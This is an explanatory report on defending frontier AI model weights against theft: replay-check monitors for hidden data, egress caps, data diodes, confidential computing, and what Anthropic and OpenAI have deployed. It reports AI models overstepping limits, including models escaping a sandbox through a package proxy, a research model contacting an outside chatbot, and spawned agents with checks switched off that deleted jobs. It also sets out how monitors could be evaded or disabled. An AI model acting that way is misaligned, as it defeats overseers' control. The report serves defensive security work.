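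The highest leak rate tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B was 0.0304 bits per token, so a faster leak might also have escaped detection. On OLMoE-1B-7B, 98% of streams escaped detection at 0.0464 bits per token. At that rate, the base-case theft would take 690 days, or 43 days with 16-fold compression.

### From 250 responses to months of traffic

A company that replays 50,000 responses a day gets through 250 in only about seven minutes. In 66 days, it would replay 3.3 million. Longer monitoring would probably catch some of the thieves that went undetected in the tests, but nobody has published a test of this.

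More calibration data would also help. Suppose 75% of honest responses trigger a threshold. With 125 calibration responses, the cautious upper bound on this rate is about 86%, so a thief who raises the rate to 80% can go undetected at that threshold indefinitely. With 10,000 calibration responses, the bound drops to about 76%, and the monitor would catch the same thief within a few thousand replayed responses, or an hour or two. A thief who stayed below the honest rate at every threshold would still escape, however much data the developer collected.

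The monitor reacts slowly to a theft that begins after a long honest period, because the estimate r averages over every earlier response. Suppose q is 10%, honest responses trigger the threshold 5% of the time, and the thief's responses trigger it 50% of the time. The score can't start rising until the overall average passes 10%, which takes one eighth of the length of the honest period. After six months of honest traffic, the thief would have about three weeks before the score could start rising.

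The tests don't include this delay, because the thief was active from the first response. The developer could avoid most of it by calculating r from recent responses only. The 1% bound would still hold, because it requires only that the monitor choose each bet before seeing the response. But the score would shrink somewhat during honest periods, because the monitor would lose bets on chance runs of mismatches.

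The developer also has to decide which responses to pool. If a thief compromises one server in 10,000, a single score for the whole service will barely change. Li found a similar problem in monitoring answer quality. When quality fell slightly on just one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, but one that scored each topic separately did.

Scoring 10,000 servers separately requires a higher alarm threshold, because each server is another chance for a false alarm. Raising the threshold from 200 to 2 million keeps the overall false-alarm bound at 1%. In the worked example, where each flagged response multiplied the score by about five, a thief would reach the higher threshold after about six more flagged responses.

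Waiting for enough replays is a bigger problem. At 50,000 replays a day across 10,000 servers, each server gets five a day. Replaying 14 responses from one server would take nearly three days, and replaying 250 would take 50 days. The developer would have to replay many more responses a day to detect a single compromised server quickly.

### When the calibration goes out of date

The 1% bound holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and serving software match those used for calibration. A popular new coding feature, for example, could change the mix of prompts and make honest mismatches more common. If honest responses crossed a threshold more often than its upper bound allows, the monitor would eventually raise a false alarm. A thief who chose unusual prompts could also make the calibration less reliable.

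The calibration responses must come from a time when the server was uncompromised. If a thief was already hiding data in the responses, the monitor would treat the resulting mismatches as normal.

Each software update may require a new calibration, and each calibration carries a 1% risk of a false alarm. A company that recalibrated every week could have up to a 52% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To limit the yearly risk to 1%, it would have to divide that 1% among the 52 calibrations. This would raise the alarm threshold from 200 to 10,400 and require more honest responses to keep q close to the true rate.

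Engineers also need to know whether a rise in mismatches comes from the inference servers or the verification server. Li solved a similar problem by regularly regrading a fixed set of answers, so any change in their grades had to come from the grader. A developer could likewise keep a set of responses from a trusted period and replay them every day. If these began to mismatch more often, the verification server must have changed.

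Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues describe a companion paper on calibration, due to appear at a workshop in Sendai, Japan, in December 2026. The paper adjusts the per-token rule so that honest tokens trigger it equally often whether the model is confident or uncertain. It also adds a test for whole responses, but that test controls false alarms only when the data are checked once, not when they are monitored continuously.

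### Small secrets

Small secrets take far less time to leak than model weights. At 0.0304 bits per token, an attacker needs about 8,400 tokens to send a 256-bit encryption key, such as the one to an encrypted backup of the weights. That is roughly 30 responses of the length Qwen3-30B-A3B produced in the tests.

Adapters are also at risk. A LoRA of 10 to 200 megabytes would take between 15 minutes and five hours to leak from a service that generates 250 billion tokens a day. The same leak would take between 17 days and 11 months from the small team in the earlier example, which sends out about 0.7 gigabytes of text a day.

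A monitor can catch a thief soon enough to protect a model's weights but too late to protect small secrets. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor caught thieves who lacked the seed after a median of 14 replayed responses. If the company replays one response in 10,000, the service will have sent about 140,000 responses by then. At the tested rate, those responses could carry about 0.6 megabytes, a negligible part of a model but enough for thousands of passwords and keys. A developer therefore has to keep such secrets off the inference servers and quickly replace any that a compromised server could have read.

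## Limits built into hardware and isolated facilities

Firewalls, rate limits and replay checks all run on computers, and an intruder who takes over the right computer can switch them off. A hardware limit stays in place even if the intruder controls every computer behind it. For example, if the only cable out of a data centre ends in equipment that can send at most 10 megabits per second, at most 108 gigabytes can get out each day, and a ten-terabyte model would take about three months to send out.

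The equipment must be unable to send data faster than the limit. This rules out many ordinary network devices, because they either support several speeds and let software choose among them or run built-in software that someone can update remotely. The slow cable must also be the only way for data to leave. A forgotten maintenance line would bypass it, and a person in the building could replace the slow part with a fast one.

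### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues use a limit of this kind as the last line of defence in their draft SL5 standard. They describe an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Staff could still work from several sites, including an office in San Francisco, over encrypted links between buildings. Each link would use two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one would not expose the traffic.

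The weight enclaves are inside this network, and a hardware cap limits how much data can leave each one. A thief would therefore have to get the weights past the cap and then across the air gap. Each enclave occupies a single building and has no network connection to other enclaves. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives that people carry.

Only tested and cryptographically signed programs may run in an enclave, and the AI chips check the signatures themselves. Staff can't write and run code there interactively. An intruder who wanted to compress the weights before sending them would have to get a compression program approved or find a flaw in an approved program.

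The draft doesn't set a figure for the cap. It assumes that protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and calls for other controls where this isn't true. The assumption is reasonable for internal research. If researchers need 10 gigabytes of text a day (about 5 billion tokens at two bytes each) from a ten-terabyte model, a cap at that level would mean that stealing the uncompressed weights takes 1,000 days. But the assumption fails for a popular public service, since Gemini 4 Neon's API alone produces roughly 125 times as much text.

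Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send less data out of the enclave. A developer can move systems that exchange a lot of data with the model into the enclave, remove the model's reasoning from its responses, and send out a summary of an experiment's results instead of the full record. The protected model could also write only a high-level plan for an experiment and have a less capable model outside carry it out. This saves the most data when the plan is short and the code is long, but the weaker model may make mistakes the stronger one would avoid.

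### One-way links

A data diode is a hardware link that carries data in only one direction. Most use optical fibre, which carries data as pulses of light. An ordinary fibre connection has a light source and a sensor at each end, but a diode has a working light source at one end and a sensor at the other, and no software can make a sensor send light back. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but an intruder who finds a flaw in its software may be able to change the rules.

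*Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes a data diode built for about $70 from two standard fibre converters and a splitter, with electrical tape covering the receiver's transmitting port. Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000, and the main users are nuclear power plants and government agencies that handle classified information.

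The difficult part is making transfers reliable, because a diode prevents the receiver from requesting missing packets again, as it would on a normal connection. In the researchers' tests, nearly all losses happened because the receiving program was too slow. Netcat, a widely used program, completed only 94% of its transfers. The researchers' own program sends extra copies of the data and checks for errors.

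A diode that points into a weight enclave guarantees that nothing leaves through it, whatever happens to the computers inside. But the model's responses have to leave somehow, so a service needs a second diode that points out. A request could then travel as follows:

1. The outside gateway numbers the request, puts it in a fixed format and sends it through the inward diode.
2. A simple machine inside checks the format and passes the request to an inference server.
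3. The server sends its response to a separate outgoing machine, which checks its format and length.
4. The outward diode carries the response to the gateway at a capped speed. If a response goes missing, the gateway sends the request again.

A thief could still disguise weights as responses and send them through the outward diode. But data can leave only through that diode, so the operator can put the cap and the replay checks there. Outsiders also can't connect directly to the outgoing machine, so they would have to send any attack on it in as a request and get it past the format check.

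### RAND's secure inference data centres

RAND used data diodes in its August 2026 design for secure inference data centres, which run finished models for users but don't train new ones. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts and uses formal verification for the protocols that connect them. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program or circuit follows its specification. The proof doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out, such as electromagnetic emissions. Simple components are easier to verify, so RAND recommends purpose-built equipment with as few features as possible.

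Comer and Young (2026) took a similar approach to the same problem in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They began with a generic data centre and removed every step and feature it could do without. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking and very few people on site, and staff can bring in only a restricted range of physical items. It runs intermittently, so users must tolerate delays. They thought adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre had "limited upside".

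RAND's claim that proven technology is enough applies to the components. Combining proven components can create new weaknesses, and RAND also recommends that developers start on detailed designs and prototypes. Other estimates for SL5 are longer. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) give a timeline of more than five years, although several of them also work at RAND. Thiergart and colleagues are aiming for 2028 or 2029. RAND's estimate is shorter partly because its facility avoids the hardest requirements, such as letting researchers train models and change code.

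Fixed software makes it harder for an intruder to install anything, but also for the operator to repair a newly discovered flaw. RAND accepts that these restrictions make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

### Confidential computing on AI chips

Encryption can protect weights in storage and on a network, but a server normally has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted everywhere except inside the chips that do the calculation. In 2024, RAND listed it among measures that were feasible within a year but not widely used.

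It works in four steps:

1. The server's main processor starts a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the server's administrators never receive.
2. The processor and the AI chip each sign a record of the software they have loaded, using keys that trace back to the manufacturer. This is called attestation.
3. The developer's key server checks these records and releases the key to the weights only if the software is an approved version.
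4. The weights travel to the AI chip in encrypted form, and the chip decrypts them for the calculation.

Confidential computing can stop a cloud provider's administrator from reading the weights, and a thief who copies the encrypted file can't use it without the key. But attestation shows only which software is running, not whether that software is secure. If the approved inference program has a flaw, a thief who exploits it is already inside the protected area.

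How much data hardware encryption protects depends on the chip. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the AI chip, but not the AI chip's own memory or its direct links to other AI chips. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those too.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much confidential computing slows a server with eight Blackwell chips. In each comparison, they ran the same machine with the protection on and off. Both work for the company Confidential.ai.

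| Task | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one chip, with tuned software | Under 1% |
| Running a 229-billion-weight model on four chips | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Training on eight chips | 10 to 13% |
| Running a model on one chip, with standard software | 35 to 39% |

The 35 to 39% slowdown occurs because the protection makes the standard software wait for each token to come back from the AI chip before it schedules the next step. Separately, encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command the main processor sends to the AI chip. In a test program with 181 commands per step, the protection made each step 2.4 times as long. When the researchers recorded all the commands in advance and sent them in one batch, the protection added only 4%. It slows training more than inference because the chips exchange far more data with one another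 during training, all of it encrypted. The researchers tested only speed, not whether the protection could withstand an attack. They used a single server, so they did not measure how much the protection slows traffic between servers.

### Gaps in the chips' protection

Thiergart and colleagues name three gaps between today's AI chips and the requirements of SL5. The first is that Blackwell relies on the main processor to keep other software out of its memory and to verify the code it runs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the protected virtual machine on that processor holds all the sensitive data before it goes to the AI chip and has full control over the chip's configuration. A flaw in the main processor's protection can therefore expose the weights even if the AI chip works perfectly. The draft standard would have the AI chip control access to its own memory, and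 cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does so.

Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. In October 2025, researchers showed that a device placed between a server's processor and its memory could defeat the encryption while the server was running. AMD explained in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because such attacks were outside the scope of its design. Intel (2025) took the same position. The research covered Intel's Xeon 6 processors, the family that Asad and Grunseid used in their speed tests. A developer that rents servers with these processors therefore still depends on the cloud provider's guards and staff.

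A thief may still be able to combine permitted operations to leak data. A model needs some operations that move numbers around in memory and others that return results. Each may be harmless alone, but a compromised main processor could order them so that weights end up in the output. One remedy is for the AI chip to accept only approved sequences. Alternatively, developers could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of them leaks data. They could do this without the chip maker's help, but it would make their software more complicated.

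Gekker and colleagues propose replacing this layered system with a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the calculations itself. It would have no operating system and would accept only the few commands needed to run a model. The weights would stay in a separate memory that the developer could write to only once. The module would not stop distillation. They aim to keep the slowdown below 10%. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production.

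### Limits on links between servers

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) studies limits on traffic between servers inside a data centre, with a different aim: to let a company prove to a foreign government or regulator that its chips are serving users and not training new models. Servers that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, while servers that only run a model (inference) can each hold a full copy and work independently. In a test on two small servers, the traffic between them was about 1 gigabyte per second during training and about 10 kilobytes per second during inference.

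Researchers found that a limit of 1 megabyte per second would prevent ordinary training from finishing in a reasonable time while still allowing text, image and video generation. Image generation came closest to the limit, peaking at 700 kilobytes per second.

The same limit would slow a thief moving weights from an inference server to another part of the building. A ten-terabyte file would take 116 days to cross one such link. The building would still need a cap on its shared outbound connection, because 1,000 such links could together carry 86 terabytes a day. A very large model runs on dozens of chips that need fast links to one another, so the limit would have to apply between groups of chips.

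Loading a model exceeds the limit because the server has to receive the whole file, so the operator would need a faster inward connection, perhaps through a diode. The prototype also relied on monitoring software that ran on the servers and reported every 15 seconds. An intruder who controlled a server could falsify those reports, so using the idea against theft would require separate hardware.

### What a network cap can't stop

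A cap doesn't stop a thief who carries the weights out on a drive. The main defence is to encrypt every drive and keep the keys elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues propose that AI chips store their keys in hardware that the rest of the server can't read. Operations on the weights would need approval from two people, and the company could split a key so that neither person held all of it. These protections matter most for the drives that carry weights between enclaves, because staff have a legitimate reason to take those out of the building.

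Two-person approval also protects against bribed or coerced staff. Under the draft, two authorised people must be present at all times wherever staff handle protected models, and everyone else needs an escort. Locked double doors would stop anyone slipping in behind a colleague. Employees would fill in a disclosure form based on the one for US security clearances. Those in the most sensitive jobs would also have interviews, and the company would repeat their checks every 13 months.

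Companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. Gekker and colleagues write in their draft that standard commercial checks don't reveal whether someone is vulnerable to blackmail or has contacts in foreign intelligence. They cite North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get IT jobs in the United States. They leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. Laws in some US states may also restrict the monitoring proposed in the draft.

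Computers also leak information through radio waves and variations in their power use. Governments call the countermeasures TEMPEST. The draft calls for shielded rooms, filtered power supplies and a ban on wireless devices. Racks that hold protected models need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might vary its computer's emissions to send messages.

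Shielding doesn't block signals that leave through a permitted cable, such as small changes in the timing of responses. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a gateway device that would remove such timing signals, along with data hidden in packet headers and in the electrical or optical signal. The paper presents a design for a demonstration device, meant to let two parties who distrust each other verify what a cluster is doing.

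Tampered equipment can undermine all these defences. A chip with a hidden backdoor could leak its keys, and a modified network device could ignore its speed limit. The draft recommends buying from approved suppliers, X-raying important components and testing a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Such tests can confirm that the security features work, but they may miss a backdoor that stays inactive until it receives a secret signal. Using two manufacturers helps, as with the encryption devices, so a developer could put two speed-limiting devices from different suppliers in series. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the US think tank IAPS, recommends that the US government map data centres' supply chains and discourage companies from buying critical components from China.

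### What isolation costs

Training a model across several sites would be very difficult under the draft standard, because the sites have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that a full set of updates for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, takes up 1.34 terabytes. Under the earlier cap of 10 gigabytes a day, one exchange would take more than four months. Any cap low enough to hold back the weights would also slow the updates, since the two are about the same size.

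Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying updates between enclaves on drives once a day, but they call the idea speculative. A method called DiLoCo already lets servers train separately for long periods between exchanges. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin used it with an exchange every 500 steps, traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. At ten seconds a step, that is an exchange about every 83 minutes. With daily deliveries, the gap would be about 17 times longer, so each site's copy of the model would drift further from the others.

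Researchers would also work more slowly because they would have to test and sign code before trying a change on a protected model. This would be a particular problem for people who study how models work internally, since they often decide what to try next from the last result. The draft reduces these delays by allowing experiments that don't need the weights to run outside the enclaves with fewer checks.

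In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) warned that the strict separation of information common in US government programmes would make AI companies far less productive. Thiergart also thought that government clearances were too slow for the industry and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. Thiergart left open whether a company could keep running models for users at all under SL5.

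The public could not use a model kept on the draft's network, because outsiders cannot reach anything on it. The design is intended mainly for a laboratory whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a model to be worth more inside the company than as a product, so the company would lose less by cutting off customers than it would today. RAND's design would let approved outside users send requests, but only if they can accept delays and fixed software.

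These measures also take much longer to introduce than ordinary security. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against criminals and insiders that a company could put in place within six to 12 months. For SL5, a company must build special facilities and persuade chip makers to add features years before the chips go on sale. The draft therefore concentrates on work that has to start early, so that a laboratory could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, without a change of course, AI will probably reach the threshold for automating AI research before any laboratory reaches SL5.

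A company could keep only its most capable model in an enclave and serve less sensitive ones to the public from ordinary data centres. But if it later wanted to sell access to the protected model, it would have to copy the weights to servers with far more outgoing traffic, where a thief who had failed to get into the enclave could try again.

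## What the laboratories have deployed and what reviewers found

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their leading models, so they can't keep every copy of the weights behind an air gap. Both companies have published lists of the defences they use instead. Most entries name a control without giving its settings or test results.

### Anthropic's egress limits

Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. A thief with the weights could run the model without the filters that block such help.

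Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the company's more than 100 new security controls. Many follow the practice of other security-conscious organisations, but Anthropic described its egress limits as more experimental and "preliminary". It said the limits were not yet low enough to make it hard for a thief to get the weights out unnoticed, but expected them to become so over time.

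The limits were useful even before they were tight, because to set them engineers had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why. Anthropic said this work had improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. It also saw the limits as preparation for keeping weights on air-gapped networks, if that ever became necessary.

In its February 2026 risk report on its models, Anthropic listed egress limits first among ten notable controls and no longer called them "preliminary". It described the weights as "multi-terabyte", which is consistent with outside estimates of the size of frontier models. Neither this report nor the earlier document gives the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how many days a theft would take.

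Several of the other nine controls make it harder to reach the weights. An employee who wants access has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Staff devices run only approved software, and only approved devices can log in to systems that hold weights. Anthropic also blocks anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its own perimeter. This addresses the gap in default-deny firewalls, which still allow uploads to the company's own storage provider.

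Two controls limit what a thief can do with stolen credentials. Sensitive systems reject commands from unapproved network locations, and users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. In an hour, a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 45 terabytes, but an egress limit of one terabyte a day would let only about 42 gigabytes through. The hourly login therefore protects the weights much better with such a limit than without one.

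The list doesn't include replaying responses to look for hidden data, although Anthropic staff co-wrote the research on that method. It also doesn't include compressing responses to allow a lower cap. Anthropic may use methods it hasn't disclosed, but the published controls mainly address direct transfers of the weights rather than slow leaks through customers' responses.

### The attackers ASL-3 leaves out

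ASL-3 covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state-sponsored hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example by developing new attacks or recruiting an employee. It also excludes about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

The standard covers "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore excludes a junior engineer with the right permissions but covers an expert hacker in the sales department.

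Despite the matching number, ASL-3 is weaker than RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders with significant access. Anthropic introduced this definition of ASL-3 when it revised its safety policy, about a week before it announced the new protections. Greenblatt, who had proposed upload limits a year earlier, criticised the change as a reduction in the security Anthropic had promised.

Other critics asked about people who work for cloud providers. Anthropic's policy treats a data centre's staff as part of a third party's environment, which needs its own safeguards, rather than as insiders. An Anthropic employee replied that, as far as they knew, the company was highly protected against partners' staff who had physical access to the machines but no permission to access the weights. They didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners. They also said that leaving an attacker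 out of the standard did not mean Anthropic would ignore a theft by that attacker.

Anthropic's models run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent controls. Its examples include audit logs, penetration tests and protection against insiders, but not egress limits. Partners may limit egress anyway, but a thief needs only one copy of the weights, and Anthropic's own limits would not stop a copy from leaving through a partner's network.

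Not every model gets these protections. In February, Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and their immediate predecessors under ASL-3, but left Haiku 4.5 and older models such as Sonnet 4 under its baseline standard. This saves effort on models that are less valuable to a thief. But some attacks on replay checks require a smaller model to help steal a larger one, and a thief could get that smaller model by first stealing a less protected Claude model.

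### What Anthropic disclosed in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on weight security. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic stated that no frontier AI developer, including Anthropic itself, can currently stop sophisticated insiders or states with newly developed attacks. That is consistent with the Financial Times report that outside assessments had placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3.

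Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, so there are more places to attack. AI models are improving faster than defences, which gives attackers better tools. And as Anthropic checks customers more carefully and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes a more attractive way to get the model's abilities without its safeguards.

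The August list has the same ten controls as February's, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them. In February it had marked a redaction on only one, the requirement for two-person approval. The company may have found more weaknesses, or it may only have described known ones more fully in the unredacted version. The public version doesn't identify the six, so readers can't tell whether the egress limits are among them.

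Anthropic disclosed a case in which outsiders got access to a model but not its weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about the access, but it had gone unnoticed for about two weeks. In that time, a thief could copy a ten-terabyte file even under a cap of one terabyte a day.

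In another failure, Anthropic's feedback contractors used models with the biological weapons filters switched off from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have caught, so nothing drew attention to the gap. Engineers could make the same mistake with a network cap if an exemption for one kind of traffic also removed that traffic from the usage figures.

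One of Anthropic's defences against distillation might also disrupt data hidden in a model's output. When Fable 5 writes a passage of 50 to 500 tokens between tool calls, a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, rewrites it before the customer receives it. A thief who had hidden data in word choices, such as "big" or "large", would probably lose most of it. But the defence fails if the thief controls the machine that runs Haiku, and it doesn't rewrite Fable 5's final answers. Anthropic's published tests measured how useful the rewritten text was for training a copy of the model, not how much hidden data survived.

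Anthropic is also moving towards keeping customer data for 30 days on its most capable models, including for customers who now have zero-retention agreements. Its stated reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Keeping the data would also help replay checks, because a verification server would otherwise have to check responses immediately, before the company deletes them.

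### Tests of Anthropic's monitoring

The best-documented tests are of a different defence, which monitors the Claude models that Anthropic's staff use as coding agents. A model trying to steal its own weights might use such an agent's permissions. In February, Anthropic described an automated supervisor that covered more than 90% of employees and ran on at least 10% of the agents' code changes and commands.

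In Anthropic's tests on staged attacks, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples, all 37 attacks from a set by the UK's AI Security Institute, and 98% of 46 from another research group. It also caught the attacks in all five real work sessions that staff had edited to include one.

Those figures cover only the supervisor, which was the first step. It flagged about 10,000 items a week, a second model that Anthropic had not tested removed common kinds of false alarm, and a researcher read around 20 transcripts. When Canale used language models to review alerts in the simulated company, they dismissed many that attacks had triggered, so the share of attacks that reached a person at Anthropic could have been much lower than 91%.

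By August the company had expanded the system, and people were reading about 50 cases a week. Coverage was very uneven, according to ai.rud.is:

| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Reasoning by models in common agent software | 100% |
| Other reasoning that involves software tools | 5% |
| Significant actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic that involves software tools | 0.2% |
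| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

If the monitor selects requests independently, there is about an 18% chance that it samples at least one of an agent's 100 requests in the category with a 0.2% sampling rate. The incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security tests all involved traffic in this category.

A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of frontier models, spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. Anthropic acknowledged that the monitoring still didn't cover all use of agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. It withheld the details to keep them out of search results and the training data of future models.

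A mistake by an agent exposed one of these gaps. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave the agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted many other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Stealing weights by the same route would not have left such an obvious sign, though the thief would still have had to get past the approval system for weights and the egress limits.

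In the August report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The main reason, according to ai.rud.is, was a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access and removed their normal safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, models acted against real targets, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic acknowledged that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". The rating concerns what Claude might do on its own initiative, so it doesn't measure how well Anthropic would detect a human thief.

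### OpenAI's route to no live internet

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted a deny-by-default policy for outgoing connections, so its systems could contact the internet only with explicit approval. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, includes a similar commitment. OpenAI runs models in sandboxes, isolated environments with "restricted egress by default". It encrypts weights in storage and in transit, requires more than one person to approve access, and logs that access in detail.

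OpenAI says its checks on these controls include penetration tests, red teaming and outside audits, but it gives no results. The models' escape through its package proxy two months later was an unplanned test of the controls. The default restriction worked, but the models got out through the exception for software packages.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first round of repairs, made in August. OpenAI redesigned its network controls so that breaking into one service would no longer be enough to reach the internet, as it had been with the proxy. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced permanent access rights. Many training and test jobs for its upcoming Astra model stayed paused until engineers moved them to the new environment, and the company held back its largest planned training run.

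OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had covered only the runs it considered riskiest. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this adds about 20% to the computation used by the activity it monitors. Replay checks would add only about 0.003% if one response in 10,000 were replayed and each replay took a third of the computation used to generate the response. The two methods look for different things, but a company that accepts the 20% increase has little reason to reject replay checks because of the computation they require.

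By November, OpenAI had gone further and was training frontier models with no live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Sandboxes restrict what each model can do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computers, and network barriers cut off the whole cluster from the internet. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

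OpenAI tests this system by having teams of its strongest models try to escape it, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. The test is demanding because such models have escaped before. But the company hasn't published how often the models succeed, and it chose both the attackers and the rules.

Cutting training clusters off from the internet should also make it harder to steal the checkpoints stored there, but it doesn't protect the copies on public inference servers. OpenAI hasn't published a cap on the total data its inference servers may send.

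### A stop order that took two and a half hours

In September, after OpenAI had introduced its 30-minute rule for serious alerts, a research model found a gap in its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert, which a person acknowledged. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

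Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November, makes the last step automatic. Every research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job is still authorised before generating output. After a stop order, Control Room denies authorisation, even if the job itself keeps running. The software briefly reuses recent results instead of checking every request, so a stop can take up to 35 seconds. OpenAI wants to reduce this delay to zero.

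Jobs in which models act as agents must also have an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to run. But as CIOL pointed out, OpenAI has published no independent test of Control Room and no figures for how often it has stopped jobs or how often the alert was false. Most of the delay in September came while people were deciding what to do, and the 35 seconds would have made little difference to that.

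The next table compares the main controls with the public evidence for them.

| Control | Company and date | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | Anthropic, May 2025 | No cap or test result |
| Two-person approval for access to weights | Anthropic, by May 2025 | No test result |
| Monitoring of coding agents | Anthropic, by February 2026 | Caught 91 to 100% of staged attacks at the first step; a METR tester later found new weaknesses |
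| Default-deny connections | OpenAI, reported July 2025 | Models got around them through an approved proxy in July 2026 |
| No live internet in frontier training | OpenAI, announced November 2026 | OpenAI's own models test it continually; no success rate |
| Control Room | OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI's own figure of 35 seconds |

No company appears to have published a red-team or audit result for a limit on outgoing data. Companies have reason to keep some details private, because an attacker who knew the exact cap could plan a theft that stays below it. They could still publish how much of a dummy weights file testers got out, without revealing the route.

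### Commitments by four other developers

Google DeepMind tied its commitments to RAND's levels in the 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It recommended security at about SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It recommended SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so Google's recommendation for a model with dangerous biological knowledge is lower than the security Anthropic says it already provides.

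In its 2025 framework, Microsoft promises to protect models it rates as high-risk against most cybercrime groups and insiders. For models in a higher, "critical" category, it expected to need physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. Company safety policies rarely name this defence, but Microsoft described it as a likely future requirement, not as something it had installed.

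xAI stated in August 2025 that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. That is close to the aim of ASL-3, but xAI gave much less detail about how it achieves it. Meta's 2025 framework sets no RAND level. If Meta judged a model to pose a critical risk, it would stop development, restrict access to a few experts and protect the model from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The last condition makes it hard for an outsider to decide whether Meta has kept its promise.

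These commitments mostly depend on what a model can do, so a company must recognise a dangerous ability before the stricter security applies. If it upgrades security only after a test reveals the ability, a thief may already have the weights. Anthropic avoided this with Opus 4 by applying ASL-3 before it knew whether the model required it.

### RAND's checklist for SL3

RAND's August 2026 profile gives companies a more specific target, a set of 262 controls adapted from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Special Publication 800-53. Many organisations already use that catalogue, so auditors know how to check many of the controls. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible for criminal groups and insiders. Companies can introduce the controls in stages.

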